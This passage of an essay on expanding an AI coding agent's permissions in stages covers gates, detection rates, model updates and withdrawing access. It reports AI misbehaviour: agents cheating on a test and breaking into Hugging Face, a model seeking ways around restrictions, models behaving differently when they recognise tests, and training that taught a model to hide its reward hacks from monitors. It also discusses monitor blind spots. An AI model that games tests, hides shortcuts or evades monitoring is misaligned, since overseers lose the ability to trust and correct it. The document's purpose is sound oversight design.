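|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Sandbox and published code only; engineers read every change | The company can test its monitoring with planted faults |
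| 26 | Read private code and data | No customer records or passwords | The agent has no outgoing connection |
| 52 | Deploy code without approval, run tests and undo its own deployments | No changes to backups, access rules or monitoring | Engineers can reverse most mistakes, and their review is expensive |
| 78 | Send data outside the company | Named services only; no free-text replies | Nobody can take back leaked data |
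| 104 | Read web pages | Separate sessions without the other three permissions | Outside text completes both unsafe combinations |

The first stage gives the agent no new permissions, but it's worth the time because it tests the monitoring before anything is granted. If the planted faults show that monitoring catches only half of all harmful events, each wait has to grow to about 43 days, and web access moves from day 104 to day 172.

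This stage also lets the company check what its reviewers see. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested AI models as approvers of other agents' actions. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's own description of an action, and 98% when they saw a trusted display of what it would do. With the trusted display, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, compared with none when they saw the agent's description. Reviewers at the company should therefore see the actual change to the code, although AI reviewers may then interrupt more good work.

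The company grants access to private code next because the agent needs it for most useful tasks. Engineers still read every change, and the sandbox still has no outbound connection. The company removes customer records and passwords because the agent can fix most bugs without them.

The hardest choice is whether to grant permission to deploy or web access next. Reviewing every change takes about 333 hours a day, so delaying permission to deploy by one stage would require roughly 8,700 more hours of engineers' time. Bad deployments are also easier to reverse than leaks. But if permission to deploy comes first, engineers stop reviewing every change, and the company loses a useful early warning sign just before the agent gets web access. A company that worries more about bad code than about leaks could reasonably grant web access first. In either order, the agent's permissions don't contain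 a minimal unsafe combination until it has web access.

The agent's permission to deploy has to exclude the software that restrains it, which it could otherwise rewrite, and backups, where a flaw might stay hidden for months. Deployed code may have its own internet connection, so the company has to monitor its product's outgoing traffic before day 52, even though the agent itself gets no connection until day 78.

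The outgoing connection needs limits for a similar reason. If the agent can read comments on a supplier's bug tracker, permission to send data also lets it receive outside text. The company therefore allows only fixed replies, such as whether a test passed. If one task in ten uses the connection, 26 clean days rule out a harm rate above about 1 in 1,000 uses, which is a much weaker result than ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 tasks.

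At the last step, the agent gets web access, but only in sessions where it has none of its other powers. It researches a problem and writes a note, which an engineer reads before the agent can use it in a separate session with private code. If one task in ten needs research, engineers read 200 notes a day. At ten minutes each, that takes about four engineers, compared with more than forty to review every task. The engineers will miss some instructions hidden in the notes, so the company should try this arrangement in a sandbox during the waiting periods between earlier steps, without changing the live agent.

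The company keeps the agent at 2,000 tasks a day for the same engineers throughout the schedule, because adding more work or more users would need a separate gate.

### What published schemes propose

Most published schemes describe levels of autonomy and leave the order of individual permissions to the organisation. The research firm Gartner (2026) defines four levels, in which an agent can observe, advise, act with approval or act autonomously. Each level requires stronger controls than the one before. Gartner also separates an agent's ability to act from the scope of its access. It predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous agents because of governance gaps they find only after incidents. Its announcement doesn't report any test of the levels or explain how it made the prediction.

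*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) grants an agent authority skill by skill. The agent first watches people work, then writes drafts in a sandbox, then prepares work that a person approves, and finally acts alone under monitoring. After the first stage, the agent is promoted only if people correct its work less often than they did three review periods earlier and the correction rate is below a set limit. Its outputs must also pass a validated quality check, if one is available, and a person must authorise the promotion.

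Taken literally, the first requirement blocks an agent that needed no corrections in either period, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. More seriously, corrections also become rarer when reviewers stop paying attention, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, and they recommend planting errors to check the reviewers. Granting authority separately for each skill also misses the harm an agent could do by combining skills that each qualified for promotion.

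In the pilot, one AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts per condition and another judged the answers. The average quality score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system learned an expert's methods. The pilot tested ways of improving answers, so it doesn't show whether the promotion rule prevents harm.

Khan and Kumar K S propose five permission levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. Their scheme requires evidence that the agent's work is finished. In their 45 sessions, an estimated 23.4% of episodes in which the agent edited code ended with no check after the last edit. Of 322 to-do items the agent marked complete after editing, only 42% had such a check. They propose requiring a rate of at least 95% before agents may work in groups that build on each other's output.

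This is useful evidence of a problem, since engineers who rely on an agent's claims would accept a lot of unchecked work. But the data come from one developer and one product, and the prototype detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed. Khan and Kumar K S haven't tested whether agents that meet their gates cause less harm.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) offers four similar stages and an example involving customer emails, which it describes as illustrative.

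| Scheme | Steps | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Observe, advise, act with approval, act autonomously | No test reported |
| Weber and Taneja | Observe, sandbox, draft, act alone, separately for each skill | A small test of answer quality |
| Khan and Kumar K S | Suggest, edit with approval, edit with verification, work in groups, deploy unattended | Measurements from 45 sessions, but no test of the gates |
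| Cheng and colleagues | Assist, collaborate, act under supervision, act within policies | An illustrative example |

Zhang and Zhang object to schemes in which good performance can keep raising the limit on an agent's permissions, because the agent may produce much of the evidence itself, such as passing tests or a clean history, and it benefits from the result. They propose a fixed ceiling that only a new decision by the user can raise. Below it, the agent can gain permissions through good performance. For the coding agent, the ceiling could rule out deleting backups, however good its record.

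Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected action can go beyond the ceiling if an independent monitor checks every such action and correctly identifies its possible effects. Every effect then falls within what the agent requested, every approved request falls within the agent's current powers, and those powers fall within the ceiling. The proof is sound, but most of the difficulty lies in building such a monitor, and they have not measured how the scheme works in practice.

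A company doesn't have to aim for the top level. Zheng and colleagues define five levels and expect most real agents to stay within the first three, all of which keep people closely involved.

No published experiment seems to have directly compared expanding permissions in stages with granting them all at once. The closest is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which people supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Some approved or refused each action, some let the assistant decide when to ask, and others set standing rules beforehand. The study compares fixed ways of granting permission, so it can't show whether expanding in stages is safer. A vendor could test this by randomly assigning new customers to receive permissions in stages or all at once, while excluding combinations of permissions known to be unsafe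 from both groups.

### When a new model arrives

The schedule reaches web access on day 104, but the model may be replaced before then. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) describes how quickly developers now replace models. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, replaced a model that was about seven weeks old, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

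The strictest response to a change in an agent's underlying model is to validate the agent again from scratch. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose that financial institutions suspend an agent whenever its model changes, discard the old baseline and validate it again. They allow no exceptions for the two highest risk tiers. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) similarly treats earlier evidence as expired when the version changes.

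*The Moving Target* (2026) found that trust-benchmark scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points across eight transitions between releases of open models. That is a good reason to measure again after a model update, but not necessarily to return to the first stage. Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents tested how failures spread and whether monitoring detected changed behaviour, but not whether restarting was worthwhile.

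If a new model arrived every seven weeks and the company started over each time, the coding agent would gain access to private code on day 26 and lose it on day 49, three days before it could deploy anything. Engineers would have to review every change indefinitely.

The company could instead let the new model start at the stage the old one had reached. This avoids repeated reviews, and the new model may be more useful and less likely to misbehave. Delay can also hurt a company's competitive position. Fortune reported in September that Google had still not released its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had expected to ship in June, and that many in the industry doubted Google could catch up. OpenAI acknowledges and accepts that its safety requirements slow its releases.

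But a better-behaved model can still create more risk, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Zhang and Zhang would suspend a grant after any kind of change that the company had not approved when it made the grant. Similarly, according to *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires no new assessment for changes that a system makes by learning, as long as the original assessment planned for them.

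Shajari offers a useful way to decide what a changed agent should inherit. The agent doesn't keep its authority just because it keeps its name and account, but the company needs to reconsider only the evidence that the change affects. A test showing that the network blocks unknown destinations should still count after a model change, because it is mostly evidence about the network. The company would need to reconsider a clean record of 30,000 tasks, because that is evidence about the old model. Shajari has tested this approach only in simulated trading. In one test, the system rejected actions that it had approved before its authority changed but had not yet carried out. The coding agent's company should likewise recheck any deployments still waiting when it changes the model.

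The middle option is a shortened repeat. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a new set, and counting how often the system chooses a different outcome. The coding agent's company could give 2,000 stored tasks to the old and new models and record whether each would change the code, ask for help or refuse. Engineers would have 40 cases to inspect if 2% of the outcomes differ, and 400 if 20% do. Some differences will be random, so the company should also run the old model twice to estimate how many.

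This count misses cases where both models change the code but only one changes it badly, so the company also has to check the quality of the changes. It can't safely limit that check to cases that look risky. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared models across six benchmarks and found that no single signal reliably predicted which answers would get worse.

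How much evidence to collect again after a model update should depend on the update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often a new model misjudged search results that its predecessor had judged correctly. The rate was 22.6% from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0, but 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash with one of the prompts. Judging search results is very different from deploying code, but the range suggests that reducing the weight of old evidence by a fixed amount would not suit every update.

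For the coding agent, a shortened repeat seems the best default. The old model keeps working while the new one does stored tasks in a sandbox. If the differences are small, the new model takes over with the old one's permissions, except that engineers approve its deployments for one more wait. The changes they reject show what it would have deployed by itself. If the company gives the old model's record half weight, this wait lasts about 16 days instead of 26 and requires about 5,300 hours of review. The half weight is a judgement that nobody has shown to be right.

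If the differences are large, the company can restart the schedule or skip the new model and wait for the next one. Skipping a model leaves users without its improvements, which may include better resistance to malicious instructions, and is possible only while the supplier still offers the old model.

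## What must be shown before the next permission is granted?

At each gate, the company with the coding agent makes the same inference: the agent has behaved well with few permissions, so it will behave well with more. That inference needs five premises:

1. The agent had a chance to cause the kind of harm that the company fears.
2. Someone would have noticed if it had.
3. Its new tasks will resemble its old ones.
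4. People will go on checking its work as carefully as before.
5. It behaves the same way whether or not it thinks that someone is testing or watching it.

Any of them can be false while the agent's record is spotless.

### Did the agent have a chance to do harm?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sorts the evidence about AI companies' internal agents into means (the harmful actions an agent could take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). A clean record is good evidence about motive only if the agent had the means and the opportunity.

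Under the company's schedule, the coding agent has no outgoing connection until day 78. By then it has done 156,000 tasks without leaking private data, but none of those tasks could have caused a leak. For leaks, n is therefore zero, and the 3/n bound on the harm rate is undefined. After day 78, the company should count only the tasks in which a leak was possible. If one task in a hundred handles private data and uses the connection, a 26-day stage of 52,000 tasks includes 520 that count. If none of those leads to a leak, the company can rule out only leak rates above about 1 in 170 such tasks.

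Blocked attempts are useful evidence in the meantime. If an agent keeps trying to reach outside addresses from its sandbox, the company has a good reason not to grant it a connection. If the agent makes no attempts, that is weaker evidence in favor of granting one, because an agent that can see it has no connection has little reason to try.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledged that the models then in use had little opportunity to cause serious harm by scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Their good record was therefore partly due to a lack of opportunity. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents had enough access to break into Hugging Face, although they were mostly cheating on a test rather than pursuing a secret agenda.

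### Will the work and the checking stay the same?

People give an agent different work once it has a new permission. When the coding agent can deploy code, engineers will hand it urgent repairs and long migrations that they used to do themselves. Suppose it causes a harmful event in 1 of 50,000 short fixes and 1 of 1,000 long jobs. If long jobs are 5% of its tasks, it causes about 0.7 harmful events per 10,000 tasks, which is within the company's limit of 1. If long jobs become half of its tasks, the rate rises to 5.1, even though the agent does each kind of job as well as before.

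The company can estimate a separate rate for each kind of work, but it will have little data on rare kinds. In a 26-day stage, the agent does only 2,600 long jobs. If all of them go well, the company can rule out rates above about 1 in 870.

The engineers may also review less carefully as they come to trust the agent. Suppose they catch 90% of its bad changes in the first month and 60% by the third. If the agent makes as many bad changes as before, four times as many now get through. Rejections also fall by a third, so the agent will seem to be improving unless the company tests the engineers with planted errors.

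### Does the agent behave differently when it recognises a test?

A model may obey a rule because it expects someone to check. OpenAI has published excerpts of its models' reasoning that show this. In one, a model was told not to use code for a calculation. It considered whether anyone would find out, concluded that the code would be visible, and decided to obey. A long record of such decisions would look perfect, but a company would be wrong to rely on it when deciding whether to stop checking.

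Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned the possibility of an evaluation much more often in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the Google model of that name, released in October, also recognises tests far more often than earlier Gemini models, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results. In 2025, OpenAI trained its o3 model not to hide or distort relevant information. The share of tests in which o3 did so fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI could not rule out that o3 had also become better at noticing tests.

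Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In a more recent study, OpenAI found that models that reasoned a lot about how they might be assessed heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests helped to rank models even though they gave the wrong rate of bad behaviour.

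Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real work. OpenAI replays employees' coding tasks, using a language model to imitate the tools' responses. A capable model under test may still notice inconsistencies in the imitation. OpenAI also recommends that developers measure how often a model recognises tests and block progress if the rate crosses a set threshold, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

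Tests also lose value when developers use them to steer training. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of Claude 4 and adjusted the training until most of the tests passed. A developer who works like this will always release a model that passes, whether or not the underlying fault is fixed. A faulty version could even pass by luck. If each of 20 faulty versions had a 5% chance of passing, at least one probably would. The company should keep some tests that nobody sees or uses before the gate.

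### What can past safe operation justify?

Safety engineers had to make this inference long before AI agents existed. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian* methods for safety-critical systems, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor first states how likely every possible failure rate is, which few experts can honestly do, and then updates those beliefs as the system runs. With the conservative method, the assessor states only one or two beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

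Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini applied this approach to self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022). They showed that, under certain conditions, a developer can soundly start with limited use and rely on a period without accidents to justify more. They also calculated how much confidence this supports.

A simple version works as follows for the coding agent. Suppose engineers have examined the access rules and are 90% sure that the agent cannot delete the backups at all. Call this confidence θ. If they are wrong, the agent deletes the backups at some unknown rate q per task. After n tasks without a deletion, the chance of at least one in the next m tasks is:

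(1 − θ)(e^(−qn) − e^(−q(n + m))) ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−qn))

The numerator is the chance that the engineers were wrong and the agent completed the first n tasks without deleting the backups, but deleted them during the next m. The denominator is the chance of a clean record over the first n tasks, whether the engineers were right or wrong. If q were high, the agent would probably have deleted the backups already, and if q were very low, it probably wouldn't delete them in the next m tasks. The risk is highest at a value in between, about 0.7/n when m equals n, and the conservative method uses that value.

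| Further work, compared with the clean record | Highest chance of a deletion if engineers were 90% sure | If they were 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as much | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| The same amount | 2.6% | 17% |
| Ten times as much | 7.3% | 40% |

Without any record, the highest chance would be 10% or 50%. The clean record therefore justifies a modest amount of further work much better than it justifies a tenfold increase.

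The method needs strong assumptions. The agent, its permissions and its mix of tasks must stay the same, tasks must be independent, and someone must notice every deletion. The engineers' initial confidence must also come from something other than the record, or they would count the same evidence twice. For harms that depend on the model's judgement, such as merging bad code, it is hard to see what could make anyone 90% sure that the rate is zero.

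The result applies only to more work of the same kind, not to a new permission. Before the company gives the agent an outgoing connection, it needs a separate argument that the agent can't use the connection to reach the backups. The company might be able to base that argument on the access rules, but not on the agent's clean record.

Replacing the model creates a similar problem, even if everyone agrees that the new one is better. *On Reliability Assessment when a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) proves that an assessor who applies their starting beliefs about the old system to the new one can become too optimistic after a period without failures.

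Suppose the old model was equally likely to be harmless or to cause harm in 1 of 1,000 tasks. The new model is equally likely to be harmless or to cause harm in 1 of 10,000, so it is at least as good in either case. After each model completes 10,000 tasks without harm, the chance that it is the harmful kind is about 1 in 20,000 for the old model but 27% for the new one, because a less frequent fault takes longer to rule out.

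### Why is a quiet monitor weak evidence?

A monitor may raise no alerts because the agent did nothing wrong or because the monitor missed it. The *detection probability*, d, is the share of harmful events that monitoring would ever catch. If the agent causes harm with probability p in each task, the company detects harm with probability pd per task. The chance of detecting no harm in n tasks is about e^(−pdn), which falls to 5% when pdn is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is therefore about 3/(nd) instead of 3/n.

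If a monitor catches every harmful event and flags none in 30,000 tasks, that result rules out harmful-event rates above 1 in 10,000. If it catches only half of harmful events, the limit is 1 in 5,000, and if it catches a tenth, 1 in 1,000. A monitor that catches none would also flag nothing, so its record can't rule out any rate.

To measure d, the company's engineers can stage harmful actions with fake data among the agent's ordinary work, without telling the people who read the alerts. They then count how many staged actions reach someone who would act on them. A flag that a filter discards or a tired reviewer closes counts as a miss.

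A handful of planted events isn't enough to justify the next permission. Four of the five simulated attacks that Anthropic planted in a day's traffic reached its researchers, but a much worse monitor could do as well by luck.

| Planted events caught | Best estimate of d | Lowest plausible d (95% bound) | Harm rates that 30,000 clean tasks rule out at the lowest plausible d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 34% | Above 1 in 3,400 |
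| 80 of 100 | 80% | 72% | Above 1 in 7,200 |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 90% | Above 1 in 9,000 |

Each figure in the last column combines two bounds that can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the company can be at least 90% confident in it, not 95%.

Planted events also have to resemble real ones, and engineers can plant only the events they think of. A company should measure d separately for obvious and subtle harms, at an alert level its staff can handle. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* tested monitoring on 17 pairs of an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one. The best AI monitor of 2025 could catch most sabotage only by also flagging more than one in five harmless actions. For the coding agent, a false alarm on every fifth task would mean 400 false alarms a day. People did worse than the monitor, despite spending an average of 103 minutes on each transcript.

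Random audits can find failures that planted tests don't cover. OpenAI first monitors a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, using classifiers that need little compute. An AI reviewer reads what they flag, and AI investigators follow up the serious cases. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers let through. If it found two harmful events in such a sample, that would suggest the classifiers had missed about 40 in total. Diario TI's *OpenAI* says OpenAI does this because it is still finding out whether the classifiers catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The audit still misses anything that the reviewer can't recognise.

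A company has to measure the detection rate d again for each model. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Stack, citing OpenAI's model card, reports that Astra's written reasoning is also substantially harder to monitor. The expected number of flags is npd, so if d had halved, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved as often as Sol. Astra may well be better behaved, and monitors can see its actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI would need d for both models to know how much of the drop in flags came from better behaviour.

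### How Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts

A monitor can raise fewer alarms while behaviour gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without properly doing the task, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty could lower the model's score for thinking openly about a hack, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the hack.

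*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related wording in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but the features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who watched only the wording would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer.

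If both measures cover the same shortcuts, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 is about 4.1). In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed about as common, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google found this in a small run that was not part of any released model, so the figures don't show how often Gemini 4 Argon takes shortcuts.

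Google avoids training its models against its monitors for this reason, according to thezvi. OpenAI similarly recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders used in training. Companies that buy a model can't check how its developer trained it, so they should look at what an agent did as well as what it wrote. For the coding agent, engineers could compare the share of suspicious code changes with the share that the agent explained. If explanations become rarer but suspicious changes don't, the monitor has become less useful.

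### What METR found in OpenAI's monitoring

Companies tend to test their own monitors against problems they already know about. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found several new ones, including some that could have left an agent's actions unmonitored.

The system also could check only about 75% to 94% of what internal agents did for GPT-5.5 and stronger models, according to an estimate reported in CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. If a monitor caught 90% of the harmful events in the traffic it saw, this coverage would reduce d to between 68% and 85%. That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the unmonitored traffic was no riskier than the rest.

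OpenAI told the evaluators, METR and Redwood, that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. By late October, the system covered all internal use of Codex, as well as all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

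In March, METR (2026) described a similar exercise at Anthropic, in which one METR staff member found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring. Anthropic has fixed some of them, and METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Each exercise took one or two people three weeks, and both times they found problems that the company's own staff had missed. This is a strong argument for having outsiders test the monitor before a major expansion of permissions.

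### What may embedded evaluators see and publish?

In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* (UA.News). In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six METR staff and set out the terms in *An Update on Independent Evaluators* (2026). It compared the six to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI published the terms of its November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our First Phase of Embedded Assessments* (2026).

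| Arrangement | What the evaluators may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, on OpenAI's premises and devices and with an escort | A broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic, from October | Much of what an employee can see | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions |
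| Four organisations at OpenAI, from November | What they need for an agreed subject | Their own conclusions, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay |

In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received only the summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They said the pilot was not meant to provide full transparency and that they expected more in future evaluations.

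Anthropic's terms give METR wider access than OpenAI's, which are limited to agreed subjects. The lack of a veto matters most when the findings are bad, but a company can still weaken a report through redactions, and even a narrow one may remove the strongest evidence. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

None of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop an expansion, and evaluators who depend on a company for access have some reason to stay on good terms with it.

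### A gate for the coding agent

On day 78, the company has to decide whether the coding agent may send data to named outside services. The agent can already read private code and deploy changes. The company wrote down the conditions below before the stage began. The thresholds are judgements, and a bank would probably choose stricter ones than a games studio.

| Condition | What the company requires |
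|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Logs of at least 99% of the agent's actions, and a list of everything they leave out |
| Measured detection | At least 90 of 100 planted leaks reach a person who would act |
| Tests of the full new set | At least 2,000 sandbox tasks with private code, deployment and the outgoing connection together, using fake data and some tests that nobody has used before |
| Unresolved anomalies | No unexplained network access, use of credentials or change to the logs |
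| Qualitative concerns | A written answer to every concern that a tester or engineer has raised |
| Stop conditions | A list of events that cut the connection, and a successful trial of the switch |
| Decision-maker | One named person, who signs the decision and the reasons for it |
| Outside review | A report from someone who doesn't work for the team that wants the permission |

The company should count only monitored tasks towards the wait, and it should lengthen the wait to allow for leaks that monitoring misses. If 90 of 100 planted leaks reach the right person, the detection rate d could plausibly be as low as 84%. At that rate, the wait has to be about 30 days instead of 26, because the 26-day figure assumed that monitoring would eventually catch everything.

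The logs need protection from the agent. OpenAI recommends storing agents' records in a form nobody can alter, and METR argues that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. This matters particularly for an agent that can deploy code, because a faulty change might accidentally switch off the logging.

An unexplained anomaly should block the next permission even if it seems harmless. Staff at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the people who restarted the tests didn't know about it. The company should therefore keep one list of open anomalies for all its teams, and the decision-maker should read it on the day of the decision.

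A qualitative concern should be enough to stop an expansion, because such concerns often come before any metric shows a problem. OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about GPT-4o, but OpenAI gave more weight to good scores. At the coding agent's company, any tester can stop approval at the gate by describing a concern in writing. Someone then has a week to investigate, and only the decision-maker can overrule the tester and must record the reasons. This will sometimes delay a good expansion over a false alarm, but a week's delay does the company little harm at this gate because the agent keeps doing all its existing work.

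The company has to write its stop conditions beforehand, because people tend to argue about what counts as an emergency once they are in one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also describes OpenAI's 30-minute limit for showing that an alert is false. The company could apply the same limit whenever private data is sent to an address that isn't on the list or any logging is lost.

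It also has to test the coding agent's switch. When one of OpenAI's agents reached the internet, apparently in the September incident, the automatic stop failed, according to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, an Israeli report on Google's new model. An engineer can do this test in a few minutes by staging a leak of fake data and timing how long the connection stays open.

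The decision-maker should not be the manager whose team is waiting for the permission. A head of security might be too cautious, since they get the blame for a leak and little credit for faster work, but the written conditions limit how much either person's bias can affect the decision. Few companies could persuade METR to spend three weeks on site for the outside review, but a security firm or another department could check the logs, plant its own test leaks and report to the board.

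If the company meets every condition except one, it can often grant a smaller permission. Suppose only 60 of the 100 planted leaks reach a person. The company could let the agent send test results to a single outside service, in a fixed format that allows only "pass" or "fail", while engineers repair the monitor.

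## When should a permission be taken back?

A company keeps learning about a permission after granting it. The coding agent had to complete tens of thousands of tasks without known harm before it could deploy code by itself, but one suspicious deployment may be enough reason to have engineers review its changes again.

### Why less evidence is enough

A company that withdraws a permission by mistake loses some useful work but can restore the permission later, whereas a permission kept by mistake continues to cause harm while people investigate, and they may be unable to undo that harm. Evidence that a permission is unsafe also takes less time to collect than evidence that it is safe. A single leak proves that the agent can leak, but ruling out a leak rate above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tasks.

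How weak the evidence may be depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, F the cost of suspending the permission if the alarm is false, and L the cost of leaving it in place if the alarm is real. The company should suspend the permission when pL is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when:

p > F ÷ (F + L)

If another leak would cost 49 times as much as a day without the agent's outgoing connection, the company should cut the connection when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2%. Suspending deployment is more expensive, because engineers then spend 333 hours a day reviewing changes. If leaving a real fault in place for that day would lead to 1,000 hours of repairs, the threshold for suspending deployment is 25%.

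Now suppose the monitor raises one false alarm per 10,000 tasks and catches 90% of harmful events, which the agent causes once per 100,000 tasks. In 50 days the company gets, on average, ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so about 8% of alarms are real. An 8% chance that an alarm is real is enough to justify cutting the connection every time, but not stopping all deployments. The company could instead require approval only for the kind of change that set off the alarm.

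False alarms waste time, and engineers who have sat through ten of them may ignore the eleventh. An agent that suddenly lacks access may also look for a way around the restriction, as Claude Mythos Preview did. It therefore helps to limit the disruption a false alarm causes. The monitor that OpenAI built for its long-running models can pause a single session, which the user can continue if nothing is wrong. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then tuned it to interrupt people less.

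OpenAI also tightened controls on its model Astra because, in August, it could not rule out from preliminary evaluations that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Such uncertainty can be a good reason to suspend a permission, even though it would be a poor reason to grant one.

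### What to withdraw when nobody knows the cause

In the company's original plan, the agent got private data on day 0, web access on day 14, an outgoing connection on day 28 and permission to deploy code on day 42. On day 50 a customer found private data on a public website. The company can respond in several ways.

| Response | What the agent keeps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the latest permission, deployment | Private data, web access, outgoing connection | The same leak |
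| Break the suspected combination by cutting the outgoing connection | Private data, web access, deployment | A web page's instructions can end up in deployed code |
| Break it by cutting web access | Private data, outgoing connection, deployment | The agent can still leak data by its own mistake |
| Return to the last stage that completed its 14-day wait | Private data, web access, outgoing connection | The same leak |

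Withdrawing the latest permission would not help here, and it would require the most work of any response because it would bring back the 333 hours of review a day. It would make sense if the harm were a bad deployment, or if the logs showed that the trouble began after day 42.

Breaking the combination is faster and usually cheaper, but the company has to guess correctly which permissions are unsafe together. It may also leave the agent with a set of permissions that it has never run under. For example, removing the outgoing connection would leave the agent with private data, web access and deployment, a new set that contains the company's other minimal unsafe combination.

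Returning to an earlier stage avoids that problem, because the company has a record of how the agent behaved there. The company also has to restore that stage's model, instructions and controls. If it updated the model on day 35, the update could matter as much as the permissions. But the leak was reported late and may have happened at any time from day 28, so the company can no longer treat the stage from day 28 to day 42 as passed. It has to go back one more stage, to private data and web access. Even that stage is safe only if the agent reads stored pages, because requesting a live page can send private data out in the page's address. By the stricter 26-day standard, no stage completed its wait, so the agent should return to the sandbox.

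When the cause of a serious harm is unknown, the company should probably cut both the outgoing connection and web access at once, then use its logs to work out when the leak happened and choose which stage to return to. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI similarly paused a broad class of research jobs, then restored them one by one. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first, and acknowledges that the changes were expensive and delayed its research.

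If no leaks follow the withdrawal of a permission, that doesn't show that the company withdrew the right one. The agent did 44,000 tasks between day 28 and day 50. If it keeps working at the same pace and leaks data once in 44,000 tasks on average, there is a 53% chance of no leak in the next fourteen days even if the company changes nothing.

### How AWS promotes and demotes an agent

Some designs make these decisions automatically. Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, described one in August 2026 in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. The design gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions, and the score determines the agent's tier. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each.

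| Tier | Score | What the agent may do | Score needed to enter from below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list, with two tools visible | None; every agent starts here |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions | 46 |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review | 76 |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Use everything, with audits afterwards | 96 |

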